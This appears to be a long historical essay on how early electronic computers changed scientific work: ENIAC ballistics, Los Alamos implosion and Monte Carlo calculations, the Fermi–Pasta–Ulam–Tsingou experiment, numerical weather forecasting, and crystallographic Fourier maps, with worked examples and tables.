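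The ENIAC had no manual yet, so the women learned how it worked from diagrams and by questioning the engineers. They came to know it so well that they could often trace a fault to a single valve. That autumn they began programming the trajectory calculation, working in pairs. Lichterman and Wescoff calculated a test trajectory by hand, in exactly the order the ENIAC would follow, to provide figures for checking the machine.

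Jennings and Snyder put the program on the machine for the public demonstration in February 1946. The night before, it worked perfectly except that it went on calculating after the shell should have hit the ground. They searched for the mistake until about two in the morning and went home. Snyder worked out the cause overnight and fixed the mistake the next day by flipping one switch. At the demonstration, the ENIAC calculated the trajectory in less time than the shell would have taken to fly it.

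The machine did not replace the human computers at once. In July 1946 the laboratory hired Homé McAllister, a new mathematics graduate, to calculate firing tables by hand. She moved to the punched-card section over a year later, and then to the ENIAC. Even there, each programmer had a desk calculator for working out test runs.

### Time on the machine and time on the job

The figure of 30 seconds per trajectory excludes all preparation. The War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946) claimed that setting the switches and connecting the cables took only "a small amount of time". The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC* says that designing and connecting a set-up took many days, and Weik reports that set-up and checking took weeks. Weik's figure seems the best guide to the whole delay because it includes checking, and an unchecked program was of little use.

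Eckert and Mauchly had expected to use each set-up for many similar calculations, so that the preparation would hardly matter. This was true of firing tables, where one set-up could serve for thousands of trajectories. But the laboratory also wanted to use the ENIAC for other problems, and each change of problem meant more weeks of preparation.

Faults also took up time. Valve failures caused 90% of the ENIAC's interruptions, and the checking routine alone took about eight hours. The Army moved the machine from Philadelphia to Aberdeen in the winter of 1946–47 and restarted it in the summer of 1947, but it did little useful work that year, according to Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*.

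Punched cards could also slow the machine down. Before the ENIAC was in regular use, Eckert and colleagues estimated how long it would take to calculate the air pressure on a pointed shell flying faster than sound. Each solution required about 90,000 multiplications, which the ENIAC could do in five minutes. But it could not store all the intermediate results, so it would have to punch 2,000 cards, which took another 20 minutes. They allowed half an hour for the whole solution. A hypothetical relay machine would need 25 hours to calculate the same solution and 8 hours to print. The ENIAC would do the arithmetic 300 times as fast, but the whole job only 66 times as fast.

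A better-known example is the ENIAC's first real problem, a secret thermonuclear calculation for Los Alamos. The War Department claimed the work would have taken trained human computers 100 person-years. The ENIAC finished it in two weeks, with only two hours of electronic computing. The rest of the time went to reviewing the results and details of operation.

To apply the time-saving formula, suppose that a hundred people would have calculated for 50 weeks of 40 hours, and would also have needed the two weeks for everything else. The calculation share *s* is then 50/52, or about 96%. The machine cut 2,000 hours to two, so *k* is 1,000, and

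overall speed-up = 1 / (0.0385 + 0.9615/1,000) ≈ 25.

Even this overstates the speed-up, because the two weeks do not seem to include planning and programming. If those had taken ten weeks by either method, the speed-up would fall to about five. The 100 person-years is also an estimate, since nobody would have attempted the job by hand.

### From cables to stored instructions

Around April 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann realised that programmers could avoid most of the rewiring. The ENIAC had three *function tables*, banks of switches that stored fixed figures such as air-resistance data. He proposed using them to store instructions, each as a two-digit number. The cables would stay in one arrangement that let the machine carry out a fixed set of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying, in whatever order the stored numbers specified.

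Adele Goldstine, who had taught mathematics to many of the human computers, wrote the first detailed plan by July. Jennings, whose married name was Bartik, led a group in Philadelphia that helped develop it. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis completed the conversion in April 1948. Haigh and colleagues argue that the ENIAC was the first computer to run programs written in this modern form. But the function tables were read-only, so a program could not change its own instructions.

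Richard Clippinger, a mathematician at the laboratory, described the new system in a 1948 report, *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC*. He expected it to make programming easier and much faster. Programs could also be about four times as long, because the function tables had room for 1,800 instructions, while the old system had only 450 program controls, according to the U.S. Army report. However, the ENIAC could no longer do several operations at once. This tradeoff was usually worthwhile, since people's time mattered more than the machine's. Programmers still had to set the switches by hand until 1951, when the laboratory added plug-in boards that they could wire in advance.

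### What the speed bought

From 1949 to 1952 the ENIAC was the main machine for calculating ballistic tables for the US Army and Air Force. The tables were useful, but each new one applied known laws of motion and measurements of air resistance to another gun and was not a scientific discovery. Producing tables faster therefore did not in itself speed up science.

U.S. Army Ordnance lists weather prediction (first tried in 1950), atomic energy, cosmic rays, thermal ignition, random numbers and wind-tunnel design alongside ballistics among the ENIAC's uses. The National Museum of the United States Army adds that universities could use the machine free of charge. Neither the Army's list nor Weik's divides the running time by field, so they do not show what share of it went to science. The best available breakdown is the catalogue of problems in the appendix to Fritz (1994), *ENIAC — a problem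 solver*.

Even the total number of operating hours is doubtful. U.S. Army Ordnance gives 80,223 hours between 1946 and 1955, and the museum gives over 70,000. The higher figure is almost every hour in those years when the machine was assembled, so it probably includes time spent on faults and testing. Weik puts trouble-free operation at about 100 hours a week in the last six years, which comes to about 31,000 hours.

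The ENIAC made it practical for scientists to attempt research calculations that would have taken too long by hand. The British physicist Douglas Hartree, who had spent fifteen years calculating the structure of atoms, used it in 1946 to study airflow close to a surface. McNulty helped him, and he published his results in *Nature*. Jennings and Adele Goldstine worked on shock waves for another visiting scientist.

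An electronic computer could also take over some experimental work. In 1945 the laboratory used its supersonic wind tunnel about 30% of the time to solve problems whose equations people already knew but could not solve on paper. Eckert and Mauchly's team expected a fast enough computer to make such tests unnecessary. If they were right, calculation made up a larger share of this research than a count of people at desks would suggest, because some of the experiments substituted for calculation.

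Demand for computing grew with capacity. The laboratory switched off the ENIAC on 2 October 1955, after two faster machines, the EDVAC and the ORDVAC, had taken over its work. They ran around the clock, calculating for rockets and guided missiles as well as guns. U.S. Army Ordnance reports that they still could not meet demand, and that the laboratory had to limit daytime runs to twenty-minute program checks.

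## Bomb calculations at Los Alamos

The ENIAC's first real problem came from Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. Uranium and plutonium were so scarce that the staff could test very little and had to calculate how a design would behave before anyone built it. In about ten years they went from desk calculators to punched-card machines and then to their own electronic computer. For a few days in 1944, people and machines raced on the same problem. The best measure of the pace of the wartime work is the number of problems finished per month.

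### The hand-computing group

In the spring of 1943, the young physicists Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson set up a group of about a dozen human computers. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes the group's work, drawing on interviews with some of its members. Many were married to members of the scientific staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, encouraged these wives to take jobs because they needed no extra housing. Recruits from the Women's Army Corps later made up about half the group and were paid less. The group grew to 25 people, making it the largest in the laboratory's theoretical division.

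Mary Frankel, who had degrees in psychology and mathematics, wrote the worksheets. Five or six people worked together in four-hour shifts, and most problems took from part of a day to a few days. Calculators kept breaking down, and sending them away for repair delayed the work. The physicists Richard Feynman and Nicholas Metropolis taught themselves to fix them by comparing a broken one with a working one. Harlow and Metropolis, in *Computing & Computers*, recall that the administration objected, then begged the two physicists to resume when the number of working calculators fell.

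### Punched cards

By the autumn of 1943 the group could not keep up with the calculations for one type of bomb. Dana Mitchell, who bought the laboratory's equipment, knew Wallace Eckert's punched-card laboratory at Columbia. *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, a chapter of Anne Fitzpatrick's 1999 dissertation, reports his estimate that a single calculation would take six to eight months by hand but three to four weeks on punched-card machines. The machines arrived on 4 April 1944, according to *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021). By then the scientists needed them for a different problem, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a metal core from all sides.

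An implosion, like a shell's trajectory, has to be calculated in short time steps, but for many points at once. Metropolis and Nelson described the procedure in their 1982 article *Early Computing at Los Alamos*, which Fitzpatrick quotes. Each card held the figures for one point in space, and a deck of cards described the whole implosion at one instant. To advance the calculation by one time step, operators took the deck through about a dozen machine operations. Each card spent one to five seconds at each machine, so a deck of 50 cards needed 10 to 50 minutes per time step, plus time for carrying cards and correcting errors. Dust in the relays caused an error in at least every third step. The operators ignored errors in the last few digits because the method was not sensitive to them.

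The human computers still worked out a few properties of each material by hand, and the machines filled in the values between. When the shock wave in a calculation reached the boundary between two materials, the arithmetic became too complicated for the machines, so the human computers took over until the wave was back in a single material.

### People against machines

In March 1944, before the IBM machines arrived, Frankel, Nelson and Feynman tested the procedure on the hand-computing group. Each woman did one operation, such as adding or cubing, and passed the result to the next on an index card. Grier had not found such an assembly line in older computing offices, and people at Los Alamos adopted it to imitate machines. Feynman says in *Los Alamos From Below* that it was far faster than having each person do every step, and that the group reached the speed predicted for the IBM machines.

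In April Feynman set up a race between the group and the real machines, partly to check that the machines worked properly. Metropolis told the writer Richard Rhodes that the women led at first. The two sides stayed close for two days, and on the third the machines pulled ahead because the women were tired.

A fresh team of people could match the machines hour for hour, but the machines could run day and night, six days a week. To do the same by hand, the laboratory would have needed three teams of a dozen people, one for each operation, or about 36 people in all. It had about twenty machine operators, so on this rough count the machines cut the labour by less than half. That was still useful in a place with so little housing. Mitchell had expected the machines to be about eight times as fast, but he was estimating a different problem and was presumably comparing them with people working in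 the old way.

### More problems per month

Feynman recalled about thirty years later that the group finished three problems in the first nine months and then nine in three months, which would be a ninefold increase in the monthly rate. Lewis counts eight problems by the end of 1944 and seventeen in 1945. Archer says the group finished less than one a month at first, and then twelve between April and July 1945. The two historians' figures are consistent with each other, and they put the increase at a little over threefold, from about 0.9 problems a month to three.

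Better machines do not explain the timing. The group had special IBM multipliers from November 1944, some of which could also divide. In January 1945 Feynman replaced Frankel, who had become so absorbed in the machines that he was using one to print a table of arctangents the laboratory already had. Yet the group finished no problems in March.

Most of the operators were soldiers with some technical training, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Feynman got permission to explain the project to them, probably in April, according to Archer, but nobody explained it to the women in the hand-computing group. Feynman says the operators then worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. Their most useful idea was to run two or three problems at once, with cards of a different colour for each. A single deck left most of the machines idle as it went round, so other decks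 could use them.

Running several problems at once raised the number finished per month without making any single problem faster. If three problems are in progress and the group finishes three a month, each takes a month. Shortly before the first bomb test, the physicist Robert Christy asked for a result on the chosen design within about a month. Feynman at first said that this was impossible, but the operators put all other problems aside, found a quicker way to correct mistakes, and finished on time. An error on one card affected only the cards next to it in the following time step, then the cards next to those, and so on. The operators could therefore keep the main deck running while they reran a small deck of about ten cards from the point of the error. The small deck moved faster, and when it caught up with the main one, they replaced the bad cards.

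According to Lewis, these calculations helped the laboratory to reject an early design and choose Christy's, which it tested successfully in July 1945. The hand and punched-card groups together had about 50 people, in a community of about 7,000, so the calculation share *s* was under 1% by headcount. At that share, the formula for the overall speed-up would predict almost no benefit from faster calculation. But headcount is a poor guide to *s* when a few people do work that everyone else is waiting for, and at Los Alamos engineers could not settle the design until they had the results.

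### The hydrogen bomb, by machine and by hand

In December 1945, Los Alamos began running a calculation on the ENIAC to find out whether the Super, a hydrogen bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, was feasible. The calculation used a million punched cards. Participants at a Los Alamos conference in the spring of 1946 judged the results encouraging, although Harlow and Metropolis point out that the model was simplified.

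In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett returned to the Super with slide rules, pencils and paper. Ulam describes the work in his memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician* (1976). They worked four to six hours a day and guessed many of the quantities they needed, such as the chance that a particle would escape a region. Within months they concluded that the Super would need far more tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, than Teller had estimated, and that the design looked unpromising. A fuller calculation, which John von Neumann and others were already preparing for the ENIAC, confirmed the main result later that year.

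Ulam and Everett finished before the ENIAC calculation because they could start at once and knew what they could leave out. Their rough guesses were good enough because the design fell far short of working. If it had been close, they would have needed the machine to determine whether it would work. The ENIAC's confirmation also mattered to people who doubted the hand calculation, including Teller. The earlier ENIAC run had been fast, but the model's omissions limited its results.

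In May 1945 IBM opened a second punched-card laboratory at Columbia to help Los Alamos calculate the radiation from a bomb. Its staff completed two time steps a day and mailed the results to New Mexico. Archer reports that Los Alamos eventually dropped this work because physicists could solve the equations faster by mathematical analysis.

### Monte Carlo

Ulam thought of a new use for computers in 1946, while he was recovering from an illness and playing solitaire. He wanted to know the chance of winning a game. The cards had too many possible orders to work through, but he could play a hundred games and count the wins. He and von Neumann saw that they could study neutrons in the same way, by following a sample of imaginary neutrons and choosing what happened to each one at random. Metropolis named this the *Monte Carlo method*, after the casino.

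Suppose particles enter a wall with two layers, and we want to know what fraction get through. In each layer, a particle has an equal chance of stopping for good, moving one layer forward or moving one layer back. We roll a die for every move. A 1 or 2 means the particle stops, a 3 or 4 means it moves forward, and a 5 or 6 means it moves back. Eight particles might move as follows.

| Particle | Rolls | Result |
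| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | Goes back out |
| 2 | 3, 1 | Stops in the second layer |
| 3 | 2 | Stops in the first layer |
| 4 | 4, 6, 3, 4 | Gets through |
| 5 | 6 | Goes back out |
| 6 | 4, 5, 1 | Stops in the first layer |
| 7 | 1 | Stops in the first layer |
| 8 | 3, 3 | Gets through |

Two of the eight get through, so the estimate is 25%. This problem is simple enough to solve exactly. Let *a* be the chance of getting through from the first layer and *b* the chance from the second. Then

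*a* = *b*/3 and *b* = 1/3 + *a*/3,

so *a* = 1/8, or 12.5%. Eight particles gave a poor estimate, but with 10,000 the typical error would be only about 0.3 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of particles, so each extra digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many.

Real neutrons can have any position, direction and speed, which makes the exact equations extremely hard to solve. The random method still works, because each neutron needs only a few more random choices and some arithmetic at each collision, but there are a great many collisions to calculate. In a 1947 letter, von Neumann estimated that the ENIAC could follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each in about five hours. A person taking ten minutes per collision would need about 1,700 hours for even this small sample.

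People had already done random sampling by hand. In 1908 the statistician William Gosset, who published as "Student", wrote 3,000 measurements on cards, shuffled them and drew small samples to test a theory. Electronic computers made the method practical for physics. A team including Metropolis and John and Klara von Neumann ran the first computerised Monte Carlo simulation on the ENIAC in April 1948, according to a reconstruction by Haigh, Priestley and Rope.

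In 1953 Metropolis and four colleagues published a version of the Monte Carlo method for studying liquids and other collections of interacting particles. Their program moves one particle a little at random and calculates the change in energy. It accepts every move that lowers the energy but only some of the moves that raise it, accepting larger rises less often. It then averages over thousands of arrangements. One co-author, Augusta "Mici" Teller, the wife of Edward Teller, had been one of the wartime human computers.

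### The Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou experiment

Metropolis's group at Los Alamos built its own electronic computer, the MANIAC, which completed its first large calculation in March 1952. Hand computing there ended in the mid-1950s, and the laboratory retired its last punched-card calculators in 1956. The MANIAC was mainly for weapons work, but scientists also used it to play chess on a six-by-six board and to try to decode DNA sequences.

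In 1953 the physicists Enrico Fermi and John Pasta began using the MANIAC computer with Stanislaw Ulam to study a vibrating chain. Mary Tsingou wrote the program. According to Thierry Dauxois's *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam, and a mysterious lady* (2008), the laboratory had hired her into a group that did hand calculations, and she soon began working on the MANIAC.

The chain was a row of up to 64 equal masses joined by springs, with both ends fixed. An ideal spring pulls back with a force proportional to its stretch, *d*. Fermi's group added a small extra term, so that in one version the force was

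*d* + *d*²/4.

For a stretch of 0.1, this gives 0.1025 instead of 0.1. The computer calculated the motion of the masses by numerical integration, as the ENIAC had done for artillery shells.

Fermi's group started the chain in a single smooth arch. Any shape of the chain is a sum of simple waves with one arch, two arches, three arches and so on. With ideal springs, all the energy would stay in the one-arch wave. The extra term lets energy pass between waves, and the group expected the energy to spread gradually until every wave had about the same share. Physicists commonly assumed that systems with many parts behaved this way, and the group wanted to see how long the spreading would take.

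At first, energy moved from the one-arch wave into the next few waves. But it hardly reached the others, and after many vibrations nearly all of it returned to the one-arch wave. Fermi died in 1954, and his colleagues issued the results the next year in the report *Studies of Nonlinear Problems*. Later work showed that the energy does spread if the first wave is strong enough.

One run with 32 masses took about 30,000 time steps, or nearly a million calculations of how a mass would move. At one calculation a minute, one person would have needed about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. A team of 32 people, one for each mass, could in principle have finished in about twelve weeks. But the whole wartime hand-computing group was smaller than that, and no laboratory would have spared so many people for a question whose answer seemed obvious. Even then, one undetected mistake would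 have spread along the chain, like the errors in the implosion cards.

The implosion calculations were simply faster science, since machines completed the same steps that people could follow, but sooner. Monte Carlo is harder to classify. Physicists used it on questions they already had, but many of these were beyond hand calculation, and the results had a sampling error, like measurements. The chain experiment was a different kind of science. The group knew the chain's equations completely and ran the experiment to find out what they implied, so there was no earlier, slower result to compare with.

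The computer had produced a result but no explanation, and finding one took about ten years. In 1965 the physicists Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal, who also used a computer, studied a closely related equation and saw the starting wave break up into separate pulses. The pulses passed through one another without losing their shape, and from time to time they came back together into nearly the original wave. Zabusky and Kruskal named the pulses solitons, and they became a subject of research in their own right.

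## Weather forecasting by calculation

Meteorologists knew the main physical laws of the atmosphere by about 1900, but nobody could use them to forecast the weather until the 1950s because the calculation took far too long. No weather service employed human computers to do this calculation, so there was no computing office for electronic computers to replace. This section measures pace by forecast skill, mainly how many days ahead a forecast remains useful.

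### Forecasting from a grid

In the early twentieth century, forecasters plotted pressure and other readings on a map, then used experience and rules of thumb to judge how the pattern would move. The British Meteorological Office also kept an index of old weather maps, so forecasters could find a similar day and see what had happened next. Peter Lynch's *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (2007) traces a different approach to the American Cleveland Abbe and the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes, who proposed to measure the state of the atmosphere and then use the laws of motion and heat to calculate how it would change.

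To do this, a forecaster marks out a grid of points, usually in several layers, and writes down the pressure, temperature, humidity and wind at each one. The equations give how fast each number is changing, which depends on the numbers at neighbouring points. The forecaster then calculates all the numbers forward in short time steps by numerical integration, as in the shell and implosion calculations.

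Suppose the wind blows from the west at 36 kilometres an hour over points 72 kilometres apart. In one hour, the air moves halfway from one point to the next. If the temperature is 10 degrees at one point and 14 at the next to the east, the eastern point cools by half the difference, to 12 degrees.

### Richardson's forecast by hand

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson heard of Bjerknes's plan when he joined the Meteorological Office in 1913. He tried it by hand in France during the First World War, while driving ambulances near the front. He used observations from the morning of 20 May 1910 to calculate six-hour changes in pressure and wind at two points in central Europe.

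Richardson (1922), in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, wrote that preparing the forms and doing the calculation took him "the best part of six weeks". Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, doubts that Richardson meant six ordinary weeks. Richardson thought that practised human computers would be ten times as fast as he was, and that 32 of them could do the work in three hours. That implies 32 × 3 × 10 = 960 hours for Richardson, or 40 days of nonstop work. Lynch thinks it more likely that Richardson worked about ten hours a week for two years.

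Richardson calculated that the pressure at the ground would rise by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal air pressure, in six hours, but it hardly changed. He blamed the starting figures for the wind, and later work supports him. In the real atmosphere, wind and pressure nearly balance each other, so the pressure at the ground changes slowly. Richardson's figures did not balance, and from such a start the equations produce large, fast waves that raise the pressure only briefly before it falls again. He took the rate at which the pressure was rising at the start and applied it to the whole six hours.

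Lynch repeated the forecast with a computer program that followed Richardson's method closely. It gave a rise of 145.4 hectopascals, so Richardson's arithmetic was sound. When Lynch adjusted the starting figures to restore the balance, the program gave a fall of 0.9 hectopascals. Numerical instability, another popular explanation mentioned in American Scientist, does not apply because it makes errors grow from one step to the next, and Richardson completed only one.

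Richardson also estimated the staff needed to keep pace with the weather. He allowed 32 people for each of 2,000 columns of air, or 64,000 people in all, and imagined them in a huge theatre with a map of the world painted on its walls. The person in charge would stand at a pulpit in the middle and shine a rosy light on regions running ahead and a blue light on those falling behind. Lynch found that Richardson's grid would have needed 204,800 people to cover the globe. Since a useful forecast has to run several times faster than the weather, he put the practical figure at over a million.

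### Why speed was not enough

Richardson's plan would have failed even with a million people, because his time steps were too long. In the 1920s the mathematicians Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy showed that the distance between grid points limits how long the time step can be. The table below continues the temperature example. Point A, in the west, stays at 10 degrees, while B, C and D, in order to the east, start at 14.

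| Steps taken | B, one-hour steps | C | D | B, four-hour steps | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 14 | −2 | 14 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 12 | 13.5 | 6 | 30 | −18 |

In four hours the air travels twice the distance between points, so the rule changes each temperature by twice the difference from its western neighbour. B drops to 6 degrees, colder than any air in the region. The errors then grow as they spread east, although all three points should be at 10 degrees after twelve hours. Avoiding these errors requires a time step short enough that nothing crosses more than one grid space.

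The fastest waves in Richardson's equations travel at about 300 metres a second, so they cross his 200-kilometre squares in about eleven minutes. He had planned on three-hour time steps. With eleven-minute steps, the theatre would have needed about sixteen times as many people, or more than three million, to keep pace with the weather.

The meteorologist Jule Charney found a way round this in the late 1940s while leading a weather project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where John von Neumann was building a computer. He derived simpler equations that left out the fast waves, so the steps could be much longer. The equations also required only pressure measurements as a starting point, which avoided the mismatch that had ruined Richardson's forecast.

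For the first trial, Charney's group simplified the problem further by treating the atmosphere as a single layer. As air moves around, the equation keeps its total spin constant:

*ζ* + *f* = constant.

Here *ζ* is the air's spin relative to the ground, and *f* is its spin from the Earth's rotation. *f* increases towards the pole, so air moving north gains *f* and must lose the same amount of *ζ*. A forecaster needs only one number at each point, the height at which the pressure has fallen to 500 millibars, roughly five kilometres up. These heights form a surface whose slopes give the wind and its spin. Each step of the calculation moves the spin along with the wind, then calculates the matching heights.

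The forecasters also needed measurements from high in the atmosphere. Richardson had very few, but by 1950 weather services had a network of radiosondes, balloons carrying instruments that radio their readings to the ground. Mathematicians and meteorologists did this work on time steps, equations and measurements before an electronic computer calculated a forecast.

### The 1950 forecasts on the ENIAC

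Von Neumann's computer was running late, so in March 1950 five meteorologists, including Charney, went to Aberdeen to use the ENIAC. According to *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008), they worked for 33 days and nights with only brief interruptions. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann, 1950) reports four 24-hour forecasts. All four were for days in January and February 1949, so the group could compare them with weather that had already happened.

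The grid had 16 by 19 points, 736 kilometres apart. The group wanted a finer one, but the ENIAC could not store enough numbers. Even on this coarse grid, the full equations would have needed time steps of 15 minutes or less, or at least 96 steps for a one-day forecast. The simpler equation worked with three-hour steps, so a one-day forecast took eight.

Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the group could just keep pace with the weather. Much of this time went on reading, printing, copying and sorting punched cards. The machine had so little memory that every time step required 14 card operations, and the four forecasts used about 100,000 cards. They also required a million multiplications and divisions. At its quoted speed, the ENIAC could do a million multiplications in about 50 minutes, but the four forecasts took some 96 hours. Additions, divisions and reading instructions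 also took machine time, but Charney and colleagues thought that better routines alone could cut a forecast to 12 hours.

Von Neumann estimated that one person would have needed five years to do the same calculations by hand. At 2,000 hours a year, this is 2,500 hours for each of the four forecasts, so about a hundred people working around the clock could in principle have matched the ENIAC. Richardson's plan had needed hundreds of thousands of people, mostly because it used more complex equations and a finer grid that covered the whole globe. But even with a hundred people, the forecast would not have been ready until the weather it predicted had arrived, so no weather service would have paid for it.

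The forecasts varied in quality. The group judged the one for 5 January "uniformly poor", because it moved a storm over the United States too slowly and distorted its shape. The forecast for 30 January got several large changes right, and the one for 31 January was better still. The last forecast was hard to judge, because much of the change happened over the Atlantic, where there were almost no measurements. Some errors came from the hand-drawn maps that supplied the starting figures, because the people who drew them had paid more attention to wind direction than to wind speed.

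Lynch recreated all four forecasts using modern reconstructions of the 1949 weather and compared them with persistence, the assumption that the map will not change. The S1 score measures errors in the slope of the pressure surface, which determines the wind. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Starting date | Height error, forecast (m) | Height error, persistence (m) | S1, forecast | S1, persistence |
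| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 January | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

Of the four forecasts, only one had a smaller height error than persistence, which assumes no change, but three had clearly better S1 scores. Richardson's wife, Dorothy, compared the published maps by eye and thought the computer's forecasts were slightly better on average. Richardson, whose own forecast had been useless, called the results an enormous scientific advance.

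Lynch also tried a slightly different version of the equation, and the height error fell in all four cases. Charney's group could not easily test alternatives when every run took a day of work. By 1952 von Neumann's machine could make the same forecast in five minutes, so people could test ideas and also produce forecasts in time to use them.

### Routine forecasts

The first real-time computer forecasts were made in Stockholm in 1954, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). The United States followed on 6 May 1955 with an IBM 701 and a three-layer model. *The decade the forecast got good* (Brennek, 2026) describes the results as disappointing. The computer's memory failed about every half hour, and the equations broke down near the equator, which spoiled the forecast elsewhere.

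Better machines had let meteorologists use more detailed models, but these did consistently worse than the single-layer equation. Lynch therefore dates regular American operations to 1958, when forecasters were using that equation again. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those people made from maps, and it remained useful for nearly a decade.

Faster computers and a better understanding of how to balance the starting figures let forecasters return to the full equations. The German and American weather services both did so in 1966, 44 years after Richardson's book. The American S1 score for one-day forecasts immediately improved by about five points. Britain had no useful computer forecasts of rain until 1972, when it introduced a model that represented more of the processes that produce rain.

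Computers also allowed scientists to study climate by simulation. In the mid-1950s the meteorologist Norman Phillips used von Neumann's machine to simulate about a month of weather from an almost uniform starting wind. Large disturbances formed on their own and exchanged energy much as real weather systems do. Within ten years several major groups were building models of this kind, which became the basis of climate prediction.

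### One day per decade

Forecasting had barely improved in the decades before computers. Bauer and colleagues find that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have since gained about one day of useful range per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They measure accuracy by how closely the predicted departures from normal pressure patterns match the real ones. American forecasts improved at the same rate, with three-day forecasts taking 15 years to become as good as 36-hour forecasts had been. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that one-week forecasts had become about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980.

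Over the same period, computing power grew about tenfold every five years, or a hundredfold per decade. Each extra day of forecast therefore came with a hundredfold increase in computing:

days gained ≈ ½ × log₁₀(growth in computing power).

A ten-billion-fold increase in computing power, roughly the difference between the ENIAC and the leading weather computers of 2006, corresponds to a gain of five days. The formula describes what happened, but it does not show that computing caused all of the gain. Satellites also contributed a great deal. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which has few weather stations, used to be much worse than those for the Northern Hemisphere, but they nearly caught up after 1999 as forecasters learned to use satellite data. Bauer and colleagues say that the effects of better models, better data and better ways of combining the two are difficult to separate,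 because each makes the others more useful.

One reason forecasts have improved slowly relative to computing power is that a finer grid requires much more calculation. Halving the distance between grid points quadruples the number of columns of air and requires time steps half as long, so the calculation grows eightfold, or sixteenfold if the number of layers also doubles. At the sixteenfold rate, a hundred times as much computing makes the grid only about three times finer.

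Errors in the starting figures also grow during a forecast. If they double every two days, halving the starting error adds two days to the forecast, and adding two more requires halving it again. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for reliable forecasts of individual severe weather events at about one to two weeks.

Forecasters have also used much of the extra computing for purposes other than predicting further ahead. Since the early 1990s they have run dozens of forecasts from slightly different starting figures to see how likely each outcome is. The one-day-per-decade measure doesn't capture most of this benefit. Even so, electronic computers helped turn a field that was hardly improving into one that improved steadily. The exponential growth in computing that followed maintained this pace but did not noticeably increase it.

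### Learned models in 2025 and 2026

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has issued forecasts since 1979, also uses a program that learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. It predicts the weather six hours ahead and repeats this step to make a longer forecast. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the program has been fully operational since 25 February 2025, and that learned models have begun to match or beat physics-based ones.

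The physics-based system has also continued to improve. ECMWF (2025) found that its forecasts became clearly more accurate after an upgrade in November 2024, and in 2026 ECMWF announced new versions of both systems.

According to figures from ECMWF (2026), one physics-based forecast takes 600,000 times as much computing as one learned forecast. At the past rate, a 600,000-fold increase in computing would have come with nearly three extra days of useful range. But the saving applies only to running the forecast, and the learned model's training data came from a reconstruction of past weather that took as much computing as about 80,000 physics-based forecasts. Lee notes in *Comparison of AI weather predictions and traditional numerical weather predictions* that learned models take their starting values from conventional weather analyses. They therefore still depend on the observing network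 and on the physics-based systems that they outperform on some measures.

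## Working out crystal and protein structures

X-ray crystallographers find the positions of the atoms in a crystal, and from them the shape of its molecules. Before electronic computers, a single map of the atoms could take weeks of arithmetic. Many crystallographers did the arithmetic themselves, so machines took over work from scientists as well as from human computers. Two measures of the field's pace are the time needed for one map and the number of structures published each year.

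### From spots to atoms

A crystal is a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction. When X-rays pass through it, they come out as many separate beams, called reflexions, which leave spots on photographic film. Electrons scatter the X-rays, so crystallographers map the electron density, and atoms appear as peaks on the map.

Each reflexion corresponds to one wave of density running through the unit cell, and the map is the sum of all the waves. This sum is called a *Fourier synthesis*. Comrie used punched cards to do the same kind of sum for the Moon. The square root of a spot's intensity gives the height of its wave, but the spot does not show the wave's *phase*, which is where its crests fall. In some symmetrical crystals, every wave has either a crest or a trough at the centre of symmetry, so the phase is just a plus or minus sign.

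Suppose that a one-dimensional cell contains two identical atoms, two-twelfths and ten-twelfths of the way across. The first three spots have intensities of 1, 1 and 4, so the waves have heights of 1, 1 and 2. At a fraction *x* of the way across, the density is

1 ± cos 2π*x* ± cos 4π*x* ± 2 cos 6π*x*,

where the first 1 is the average density. The correct signs are plus, minus, minus. The table covers half the cell, and the other half is its mirror image.

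| Twelfths across | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | Density, correct signs | Density, all plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

With the correct signs, the density peaks at two-twelfths, where the atom is. More waves would sharpen the peak and flatten the ripples. If all the signs are plus, the same three spots give a false structure with a large atom at the edge of the cell. Three waves have eight possible combinations of signs, but a hundred waves have far too many to try.

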